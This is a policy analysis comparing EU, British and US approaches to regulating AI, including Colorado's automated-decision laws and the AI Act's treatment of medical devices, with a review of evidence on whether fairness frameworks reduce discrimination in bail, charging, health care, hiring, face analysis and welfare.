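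The EU has one general AI law but many regulators. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), national authorities keep the main responsibility for AI in policing, border control, courts and finance. The European Commission's AI Office supervises many of the systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. For regulated products such as medical devices, the AI Act applies alongside existing product law. The EU can therefore use sector expertise to enforce general duties, if national authorities have enough of it.

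Britain has general principles but no general AI law. In 2023 the government published five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It asked regulators to apply them with their existing powers. The Financial Conduct Authority covers AI in financial services, for example, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers it in medical devices. Al-Maamari concludes that this approach lets regulators respond quickly but may leave uneven coverage. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has also warned of gaps.

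Principles do not give a regulator new powers, and in a field without a strong regulator nobody can enforce them. British police used live facial recognition for years before the government decided the technology needed its own statute. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

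The United States has no general federal AI law. Agencies regulate AI within their own fields, and states fill some of the gaps. The table shows the main rules for three uses.

| Use | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alert | Device law; AI Act from August 2028 | Device law | Device law |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Equality and data protection law; AI Act from December 2027 | Equality and data protection law | Discrimination law; special rules in some states and cities |
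| Risk score used by a court | Human rights and data protection law; AI Act from December 2027 | Human rights, equality and data protection law | Constitutional law; special rules in some states |

All three have a device regulator, so they treat the alert similarly. A general law makes the most difference to the job applicant and the defendant, whose fields have no equivalent of the FDA.

### The American dispute over pre-emption

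Companies that sell AI across the United States complain about following different rules in each state. The Trump administration wants federal law to override many of those rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, reports that 40 state attorneys general and hundreds of legislators opposed the plan, although Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan from a budget bill.

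In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's law in the order. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needs court rulings or an act of Congress to block these laws. In early December 2026, the new rules in Colorado and California were still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

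The complaint that state rules conflict is fair. California's rules on automated decisions apply only if software replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's apply if the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A hospital chain that hires nurses in both states may therefore need two procedures for the same software, and a single national rule would be simpler.

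Pre-emption helps applicants only if Congress replaces the state rules it removes. The ten-year ban would have blocked state rules without creating federal ones, leaving the same gaps as the sector approach but without its expertise. The president's order asked his advisers to draft a federal law, but told them not to propose overriding state rules on a state's own use of AI. Idaho's disclosure law for pretrial tools would therefore probably survive, while a law protecting job applicants might not.

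### A medical device under two European laws

Once the high-risk duties apply, the company that sells a new deterioration alert to the Lisbon hospital will have to comply with both device law and the AI Act.

| Subject | Device law | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Reduce risks to patients and users | Reduce risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Evidence | Show that the alert is safe and works as claimed | State its accuracy; protect it against attacks specific to AI |
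| Training data | No detailed rules | Use sufficiently representative data and check for bias |
| Human oversight | Design the alert and its instructions to limit mistakes by users | Let a person understand, override and stop it |
| After sale | Monitor safety and report serious incidents | Monitor compliance with the Act; report breaches of fundamental rights |
| Hospital's duties | Few for a hospital that buys the product | Assign competent overseers, monitor the alert and keep logs |

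The two laws overlap most in their paperwork. Both require risk management, technical documentation, a quality management system and monitoring after sale. The AI Act already lets a manufacturer combine these requirements in one technical file and one assessment. MedTech Europe's warning about a "separate conformity pathway" is therefore overstated. But the single assessment will cover more, and only bodies designated under the AI Act may carry it out. If too few bodies are designated in time, useful products could be delayed even though no step is duplicated.

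How far the AI Act applies to a product depends on which section of the Act's Annex I lists the relevant product law. Products under Section A laws must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B laws, and the EU has to write any AI requirements into the product law instead. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) describes how the European Parliament voted in March 2026 to move every Section A law, including medical device law, to Section B. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the final agreement in May exempted industrial AI after pressure from Germany, but did not exempt medical devices.

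Device makers got a smaller concession. Under the amendment that the European Union adopted in July, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit for particular products where product law already gives equal or better protection. It can limit most of the provider's duties, including those on risk management, data and human oversight, but it cannot limit the deployer's duties in Article 26 or lower the overall level of protection. For instance, the Commission could excuse the alert's maker from setting up a second quality management system, but it should keep the bias checks because device law has no detailed equivalent.

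A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 could go much further by moving devices to Section B as part of a wider revision of device law. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act applying them. The Commission would also update the safety requirements in device law to take account of the AI Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*.

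The Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. The same day TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but Health Action International, which does not, similarly argues that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU (2026), which has yet to agree its own position. A company designing an alert now therefore can't be sure which rules it will face in August 2028.

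Machinery did move to Section B, and its treatment suggests what could happen to devices. The Commission must add requirements on data, human oversight, cybersecurity, quality management and incident reports to machinery law by August 2028, but the list it has to work from leaves out Article 26. If the EU did the same for devices, the company would still have to design an alert that nurses can override, but the Lisbon hospital would no longer have a duty under the AI Act to assign competent people to supervise it.

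The hospital might also find it harder to test for bias. Article 4a permits the use of ethnicity data to find and correct bias, but the amended Act, read literally, would no longer apply it to high-risk devices in Section B. Legislators could avoid this by repeating the permission in device law.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a general law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and several other matters. Governor Polis signed it despite reservations, and the legislature later delayed its effective date to June 2026.

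In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued over the act, claiming that some provisions violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department asked to join the case. EPIC points out that the law that replaced the act removed many of the disputed provisions, which may leave the court with little or nothing to decide. If so, the case will not settle whether a state can require companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and other states considering such a law will face the same legal risk.

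The legislature replaced the act quickly. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the new bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No; older discrimination laws still apply |
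| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice that the system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Yes, where technically feasible | Yes, where commercially reasonable |

Suppose a Denver hospital uses software to screen nursing applicants, and the software misreads one nurse's 12 years of experience as 2. If the hospital rejects her, it must explain the software's role and tell her how to get more information. She can have the error corrected and ask for a human review, which is defined more strictly here than in most laws. The reviewer must look at the evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer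 must not default to the software's result.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets the nurse correct facts but not a score or prediction, and she cannot sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days of work a week, to help write rules for seven fields and begin enforcing them.

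More importantly, the new rights depend on individuals noticing a problem. If the software rejects older nurses twice as often as equally qualified younger ones, each rejected nurse may find that all her data are correct. An impact assessment could have revealed the pattern because the hospital would have had to look at all its applicants together. Defenders of the change can reply that "reasonable care" was vague and that no court had ruled on how large a gap between groups would be too large. But the legislature could have clarified the duty without dropping the assessments, for example by setting a gap size that triggers an investigation.

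The new act improves on many laws in how it assigns liability. If a nurse sues for discrimination under older state law, the court must divide fault between the hospital and the software company according to their conduct. The act also generally voids contracts that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, so a large vendor cannot use its bargaining power to shift the whole risk to a small clinic.

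The attorney general had until 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect, to write rules on explanations, correction and human review. He may give different guidance for different fields. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups objected to his proposed rules because they leave little time to comply and may conflict with existing laws. The objection about time is reasonable, since a company cannot finish preparing for rules that are not final. A short delay in enforcing the detailed rules would address it without permanently weakening anyone's rights.

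### What the Colorado act leaves to other laws

The new act covers decisions about health care, insurance and essential government services, but its exemptions remove much of health care. They treat different industries very differently:

- **Lenders** can use the notice that federal lending law requires, but only if it also meets the state's requirements.
- **Insurers** count as complying, in their insurance business, if they are subject to a state statute that forbids unfair discrimination by their algorithms.
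- **Hospitals and other organisations covered by federal medical privacy law** are exempt from most of the act, except when they make decisions about employment. They must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and extra information if software helps decide who gets financial assistance.
- **Medical devices under FDA oversight** are outside most of the act.

The exemption for lenders is the best designed, because the federal notice replaces the state one only where it serves the same purpose. The exemption for insurers is defensible because the insurance statute bans unfair discrimination and the new general act does not, but that statute does not guarantee customers an explanation. The hospital exemption is hard to justify, because medical privacy law controls who can see a patient's records and has little to do with whether a prediction based on them is accurate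 or fair. A care-management algorithm like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied could therefore escape both FDA oversight and most of Colorado's act.

Colorado passed two narrower health care laws in the same session, according to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff. One sets requirements for health insurers that use AI in utilization review, where they decide whether treatment is necessary, and bars insurers and public programmes from paying for psychotherapy conducted by AI. The other restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy. Specific rules like these are easier to follow than a duty of reasonable care, but neither law is aimed at alerts that miss patients or algorithms that rank them for extra nursing.

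Policing got no similar additions. Three bills to limit police access to data failed. They would have restricted the use of historical location data from licence plate readers, regulated how police collect, share and destroy surveillance data, and stopped agencies from obtaining personal data from third-party platforms for investigations. The general act does not fill the gap, because the fields it lists include neither policing nor the courts. Colorado police are still subject to a 2022 law on public agencies' use of facial recognition, but the 2026 act offers no protection to a defendant with a pretrial risk score.

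One state's legislative session is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect if sector rules depend on political support. Patients' groups, doctors and insurers all lobby on health care. People the police have tracked often don't know it and seldom have lobbyists.

### What general principles lose in translation

When a regulator turns a general principle into a sector rule, the principle usually becomes clearer but also narrower. American health regulators, for example, partly turned "fairness" into a duty to check whether a tool's inputs include race or sex. That check misses a model that discriminates through insurance costs.

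The regulator's purpose also shapes the rule. A device regulator asks whether a product is safe and works as intended. The alert could pass that test in every hospital that buys it and still reach mostly wealthy patients, because poorer hospitals cannot afford it. Nobody should expect the FDA to solve unequal access, but if officials apply a principle only through device law, no one will be responsible for such problems.

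Harms can also arise when information passes from one sector to another. Suppose a hospital's software marks a patient as potentially violent because she shouted during a seizure, and the hospital shares the warning with the police. A year later, officers handcuff her during a routine call. The hospital used the warning to protect nurses, and the police had no part in producing it, so each regulator may see only a minor problem in its own field. A general duty to reassess a system before using its output for a new purpose would make someone responsible for the whole process.

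General laws have the opposite weakness. They can require the warning to be accurate, but they cannot easily specify for a nurse which symptoms justify it, or for an officer when it should expire. Setting those details requires medical and police expertise, regardless of who writes the basic duty.

### Combining the two

A sensible hybrid would set a small number of general duties and let sector regulators write the details. The general duties would apply by default, and a sector rule could replace one only if it protected people at least as well, compared duty by duty. The EU's 2026 amendment works roughly this way for devices, as does Colorado's rule for lenders. Moving a whole product category to Section B does not follow this approach, nor does exempting every hospital because it follows a privacy law.

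Each duty needs a separate check because a law with a good rule on one subject may have weak rules on others. For the Lisbon alert, device law's requirements for clinical evidence are probably better than anything in the AI Act, so a second set of clinical tests would be wasteful. Device law's rules on training data are weaker, so the AI Act's should remain. The hospital's duties under the AI Act should also remain, because device law puts most of its duties on manufacturers, who do not control how many alerts a nurse has to answer in a shift.

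The main objection to this design is that companies would face uncertainty while officials compared dozens of provisions, and might prepare for a duty that later disappeared. Fixed deadlines would help, as would naming one lead regulator for each product, so that a hospital did not receive conflicting instructions from two. Officials should also compare enforcement, because a sector rule can match a general duty word for word and still protect nobody if its regulator has stopped applying it, as may be happening with the American anti-discrimination rule for clinical tools.

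Where a field has no capable regulator, the general law should name one with the power to inspect a system before use and suspend it afterwards. A county court has no equivalent of the FDA to approve its risk score, and Britain's experience suggests that asking existing bodies to apply principles is not enough to govern police use of AI. The named regulator could borrow statisticians from the health or finance authorities, since false positives are calculated the same way for defendants as for patients.

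## Whether the frameworks reduce discrimination

A framework reduces discrimination only if one of its duties covers the system, the organisation complies, and complying changes the system or how staff use it. That change must then alter decisions about people in a way that narrows the gap between groups. New York City's hiring law seems to have failed mostly at compliance, since few employers published audits. Fair lending examinations went a step further and led many lenders to search for better models, but the study of those lenders did not measure what happened to borrowers.

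Losses at each step compound. Suppose a law covers 80% of the systems that discriminate, 60% of the organisations using them obey it, half of those find and fix the fault, and staff follow the improved output in 70% of cases. The law would improve only about 17% of the decisions it was meant to improve (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7). A study of one step can therefore find good results even if most defendants or patients are no better off.

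No study appears to have followed a complete risk-based framework through all these steps to its effect on gaps between groups. Some frameworks are too new. The EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet, Colorado repealed its 2024 act before it took effect, and the Council on Criminal Justice published its framework only in 2026. The best evidence concerns narrower changes, such as a new recommendation to judges or a corrected medical formula.

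### Pretrial scores and the judges who use them

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the assessment the state used from March 2011, which had 12 yes-or-no questions and a maximum of 24 points. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a missed hearing (2), a past misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, which was moderate risk but one point short of high risk. Judges learned the risk level but not the score.

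In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Because the risk scoring did not change, Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. She examined 142,089 cases from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, as a comparison group. Before the law, white and Black defendants had received bail without having to pay about equally often. The recommendation raised the share who received such bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, creating a racial gap among people with the same scores.

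Most of this gap came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. Suppose a rural judge sees 95 white and 5 Black low-risk defendants, and responds to the law by raising the share released without money bail by 20 percentage points for each group. A city judge sees 50 of each and raises the share by 5 points for each. Both judges treat the two groups the same, but across both courts the increase is 15 points for white defendants and 6 for Black defendants. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

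She suggests that judges in racially mixed counties expected the recommendation to give them less political protection if a released defendant committed a crime. This is plausible, since Kentucky's judges are elected, but the data do not establish it. The link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was also no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether the county was rural.

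The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so part of the apparent effect of the recommendation could come from the risk level itself. Albright estimated that judges had already consulted the level in about 81% of cases. Adjusting for this reduced her estimate of the effect for defendants near the high-risk boundary from 7.6 to 6.2 points, so the new requirement does not explain most of the effect.

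Easier bail terms also led to only a small rise in pretrial releases. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The increase is smaller than in Albright's study partly because a defendant who pays money bail also counts as released. Judges outside Kentucky also depart from recommendations. *Judging Risk*, an article by the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

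A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced stronger evidence. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judicial officers saw a risk score and a bail recommendation in a random half of first hearings. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age, the current charge and criminal history but not race or sex. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score changed some decisions. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the score was available and 58% when it was not.

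The trial found no significant effect on new crimes, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. In the group with scores, 28% of defendants were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Danser and colleagues think the score may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in this county. They also estimate that the type of bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so even an excellent score could have done little to reduce crime or missed hearings.

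Overrides seem to have helped some defendants in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, but following it automatically would have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have been rearrested without it, including more non-white defendants. In Kentucky, by contrast, human discretion widened a racial gap. This difference is a reason to measure overrides in each court instead of assuming that they are good or bad.

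The trial covers a single county, and a lack of significant effects does not rule out small ones. The same officials decided cases with and without the score. If they applied what they learned from the score to cases without it, the two groups would look more alike and the trial would underestimate the score's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit this problem by studying only first arrests.

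*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) examined Virginia's use of a risk score in sentencing nonviolent offenders, rather than in pretrial release. It found that judges responded to the score, but detected no fall in imprisonment or reoffending. Albright notes that judges in this study, too, may have been more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same score. Because Virginia did not assign the scores at random, other changes in its courts could have affected the results.

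New Jersey saw much larger changes. In January 2017 it began using the Public Safety Assessment statewide, almost abolished money bail and set deadlines for trials. According to the state's courts, about 6,000 fewer people were in jail on a day in October 2018 than on the same day in 2012, including about 3,000 fewer Black people. But Black people still made up 54% of the jail population, the same share as before. Whether this is a great improvement or no change depends on whether one looks at the number of Black people in jail or their share. The assessment may have contributed little, since New Jersey changed its bail law at the same time and the jail population had begun to fall before the reform took effect.

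### Hiding race from prosecutors

California is trying to remove information that could bias a decision instead of supplying a prediction. Since 2025, its prosecutors have had to make an initial charging decision after reading a police report with race, names and skin colour removed. They then read the full file and make a final decision. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, software they had developed to edit the reports. bc2 also removes locations, hairstyles and eye colour, which the law does not require. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

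The researchers requested public records in all 50 states and obtained 4,879 police reports from 42 of them. To measure how well bc2 followed the law, they selected 1,067 longer reports and used a separate AI model to look for anything bc2 had missed. People also labelled a random sample, which the researchers used to correct for that model's mistakes. Even one missed name in a 10,000-word report counted as a failure. By this standard, bc2 met the legal requirements in 96.7% of reports.

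Testing also improved the software. An early version missed something it should have removed in 30% of reports. It sometimes overlooked police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. After the researchers rewrote its instructions, the figure fell to 6.7%, counting the extra categories. They measured the improvement on the same reports they had used to find the faults, so bc2 may do slightly worse on new ones.

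A report can follow the law and still reveal someone's race. To test this, the researchers had an AI model rate clues in 1,445 reports, then used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. The table shows how often the predictions would correctly identify which of two people was white, given one random white person and one random non-white person from the same county. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

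| Clues available | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 82% |
| What remains if the software follows the law perfectly | 70% |
| What remains if it also removes the extra categories | 63% |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 53% |

A prosecutor has to know the basic facts, so 53% is the practical minimum. Under the legal requirements, the figure is 17 percentage points higher, and removing the extra categories eliminates about 43% of that gap. Walia and colleagues reasonably conclude that California should consider requiring the removal of locations and more physical descriptions. But an experienced local prosecutor may notice different clues from those an AI model uses.

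None of this shows whether prosecutors make fairer decisions. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) reports on an earlier pilot with just over 400 reviews of edited reports at a large district attorney's office. It found no significant change in charging after adjusting for differences between cases. Prosecutors there had shown little sign of racial bias beforehand, so there may have been little to correct. The sample was also small, and staff could reassign cases or skip the review, so assignment was not fully random.

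In the pilot, prosecutors favoured charging in 68% of cases when they read the edited report, but charged in only 57% after seeing all the evidence. They may have been less sympathetic to an anonymous suspect, or may have expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence. Either way, making the first decision final could increase the number of people charged, even if prosecutors treated every race alike.

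A larger trial should show whether hiding race reduces the racial gap in charging. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), the trial's registration, describes a plan to randomly assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to the new procedure or the usual one. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but they did not report its results.

### Correcting the kidney formula

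The clearest recent success in health care came from correcting a formula that used race directly. For years, American laboratories estimated kidney function with a formula that raised the result by about 16% if the patient was Black. Patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis. The formula raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21, so he could not yet accumulate time unless he was on dialysis, although a white patient with the same test result could.

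In 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American waiting list, banned formulas that adjust for race. The ban would help future patients but not restore the waiting time others had already lost, so from January 2023 transplant hospitals also had to look for Black patients whom the old formulas had delayed and apply to have their waiting time corrected.

By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time, according to figures the network's operator gave the Associated Press. More than 2,800 of them had received a transplant. Waiting time strongly influences who gets a kidney, so the correction almost certainly helped some patients get one sooner. But many of the 2,800 would have received a kidney anyway, so that figure overstates the number of extra transplants. The number of donors and the rules for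 sharing kidneys between regions also changed in these years, so simple comparisons of transplant rates before and after the correction are unreliable.

The correction could not help every Black patient. A patient needed old test results showing that the formula had delayed him, and one whose doctor had never referred him to a transplant hospital might not have been on the list. Because kidneys are scarce, the correction also made some other patients wait longer, which is fair if they had moved ahead only because the formula was faulty.

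### A hospital framework and a care-management model

*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a general framework. It describes how the University of California, Davis, applied the framework's nine steps to a model that helps staff choose patients for extra care. The steps include consulting affected communities, examining missing data, testing the model for separate groups and monitoring it afterwards. The model predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays, which measure need better than total costs do.

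The team compared the model's predictions with what happened to 114,311 patients over the following year. Its predictions were too low for Black and Hispanic patients relative to white patients. At the same predicted risk, both groups had roughly 14% higher odds of an unplanned hospital stay than white patients. Predictions were also relatively low for people in the least healthy neighbourhoods.

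Which group appears to have been disadvantaged depends on the measure used. At the threshold staff used to choose patients for outreach, the model flagged the following shares of people who later had an unplanned hospital stay.

| Group | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Black | 51% |
| White | 39% |
| Hispanic | 35% |
| Asian American and Pacific Islander | 30% |

The model therefore underestimated Black patients' risk relative to white patients' but still identified a larger share of the Black patients who needed hospital care. This is possible because more Black patients had high predicted risks. Someone who looked only at the predictions might lower the threshold for Black patients first, although the model missed more of the Asian American patients who later went to hospital.

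The hospital kept its threshold, partly because it had too few staff to contact more people. It also trained staff in how to approach patients and changed when they called. These changes may well have helped, but Gupta and colleagues did not measure whether more Black or Hispanic patients received care, or whether gaps in hospital stays shrank. They also had no comparison group, such as similar clinics that used the model without the framework. Their claim that BE-FAIR "enhances the fairness and equity of healthcare delivery" therefore goes further than their evidence. They do show that a well-resourced hospital can find differences that are not visible in a single overall accuracy figure.

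### Public audits of face analysis

Publicity can lead companies to fix a fault even without a legal duty. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after the first results became public.

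| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The second audit added Amazon and Kairos. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%, so the pressure may have worked only on the three companies named in the first audit. But the researchers had no earlier results for the Amazon and Kairos products, so these may also have been improving. The three named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so their products may have improved more on the test than in ordinary use.

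These products are old, and related software has since shown large racial gaps. In 2019 NIST found that many facial recognition algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Better technology reduces discrimination only if people choose to use it. British police were still using search software with a large racial gap in 2025, years after some companies had shown that such gaps could be reduced.

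### An audit of a whole hiring process

Fixing the software may not be enough if discrimination enters elsewhere. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. Its staff search a commercial database and choose whom to shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022.

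Overall results looked fair, with women making up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those who got jobs, a difference that was not statistically significant. But gaps appeared in some kinds of work. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000 a year, 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men reached the shortlist, an impact ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76. The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce.

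The audit cannot show what caused these gaps. The agency's records left out candidates' skills and experience, and 24% of the records also left out gender. Staff could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, and the database's supplier kept its matching method secret. The large sample does not make up for this missing information, and because one person could appear in many pairings, the results are less certain than they would be with 497,000 separate people.

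The gap between men's and women's chances of reaching a shortlist fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to reduce it. The overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%. Halving both men's and women's rates would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points, so lower rates explain only part of the change. If the city had adopted a fairness framework in 2018, officials could easily have credited it with the narrower gap. This is a strong reason not to judge a framework by comparing one organisation before and after adopting it.

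Galdón-Clavell recommends monitoring fairness continuously, because an audit in 2017 would have found a much larger gap than one in 2022. Her organisation, Eticas, conducts audits and could benefit from this advice, but the advice is still sound. To close the gap, someone at the agency would also need the power to change search practices or reject the supplier's software.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

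Amsterdam went further than most organisations would to try to make a risky system fair. The city wanted a model to identify welfare applications that deserved closer investigation. In 2025 *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported that the city had consulted experts, chosen an explainable model, tested it for bias and sought advice from a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

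The model's first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. Developers reduced the gap by giving some past cases more weight in the training data. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications, and this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did without finding more problems, so the city abandoned it.

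The safeguards protected future applicants from a model that was neither fair nor useful. A city that relied only on the results from historical data would have started using it permanently. But the pilot was short, and some groups contained few wrongly flagged people, so chance may explain part of the reversal. After the model was cancelled, caseworkers continued to decide whom to investigate, and their choices may also have been biased.

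Amsterdam's experience is good evidence for running a pilot with a real possibility of cancellation. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the framework, because nobody knows whether the city would have made the same decision with only the pilot and a comparison of error rates.

### Corrections and frameworks

The cases differ in how much each organisation changed and in how far researchers followed the effects.

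| Case | What changed | Furthest step that researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | A recommendation for judges | Racial gap in bail decisions |
| Dane County | A score and a recommendation | Racial gaps in outcomes |
| New Jersey | A score, bail law and trial deadlines | Racial make-up of jails |
| California | The information prosecutors see first | How well the software hides race |
| Kidney formula | A formula and past waiting times | Waiting time and transplants |
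| BE-FAIR | A hospital's process for governing a model | The model's accuracy for each group |
| Gender Shades | Publicity about companies' errors | The software's errors for each group |
| Amsterdam | A model with many safeguards | Errors for each group in a pilot |

Barcelona is not in the table because the audit measured existing gaps and did not test a change. None of the cases shows that a complete set of duties, from impact assessments to monitoring, narrowed a gap in how people were treated.

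The kidney correction had advantages that a general framework usually lacks. Doctors knew which part of the formula was wrong and had a replacement. A single organisation could order every transplant hospital to act and could count the patients who gained waiting time. A duty to "manage bias" does not specify what is wrong with a court's risk score or what would fix it.

A framework could still help organisations find such faults sooner. Hospitals used the old kidney formula for years although its use of race was public knowledge, and a regular review might have forced them to justify it earlier. But students and doctors campaigned against the formula, and two medical societies recommended a replacement in 2021, so its removal cannot be credited to AI frameworks. To show that a framework has an added benefit, researchers would have to compare organisations that follow it with similar ones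 that face only this kind of pressure.

### A study that could settle the matter

A state could test a framework by introducing it in different courts at different times. Suppose 90 county courts already use the same pretrial risk score. Researchers would record a year of decisions in all 90, then choose at random which 30 adopt the framework first. Another 30 would follow a year later and the rest a year after that. Researchers would use the courts still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the framework. Since the state could not train every court at once, drawing lots would be a fair way to decide the order.

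Suppose the first courts jail 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants before the framework takes effect, and 24% and 18% afterwards. The gap falls from 10 points to 6. If the gap in the waiting courts falls from 10 points to 8 over the same year, the framework's estimated effect is a reduction of 2 points, not 4. This comparison would avoid crediting a framework with a change like Barcelona's, which happened without one.

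Researchers should report the jailing rate for each racial group as well as the gap between groups, since a court could close the gap by jailing more white defendants. They should also adjust for criminal history and current charges, because the groups may differ in ways that legitimately affect the decision. But they should publish the unadjusted results too, since past discrimination can influence criminal records.

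At each court, the study would measure every step at which a framework can fail:

- whether staff completed the impact assessment and tested the score for each group;
- whether the court changed the score, its threshold or its instructions to judges;
- how often judges followed the score, for each group and each judge;
- how many people they jailed and for how long, and how many released defendants missed court or were rearrested.

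If nothing improved, these records would help explain why. For example, a court whose judges ignored its revised score would need a different remedy from one that had filed an impact assessment but changed nothing.

The study could also separate the effect of correcting the score from the effect of the full framework. When a court's turn came, researchers could randomly assign it either the corrected score alone or the corrected score with the full framework. If both groups of courts improved equally, the framework's extra duties would have added little to fairness, although they might still protect defendants' rights in other ways. If the courts with the full framework improved more, legislators would have evidence that the extra work was worthwhile.

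Such a study would have to be large. The race-blind charging trial was planned for 49,000 cases because its designers expected a gap of only 2.75 points. With that many cases, they calculated an 81% chance of detecting the effect if the new procedure removed 90% of the gap. A study that assigned whole courts would need more cases, because defendants in the same court share judges and local policies. Adding courts would help more than adding cases from the same courts, as the differences between judges in Kentucky suggest, so several states might have to take part.

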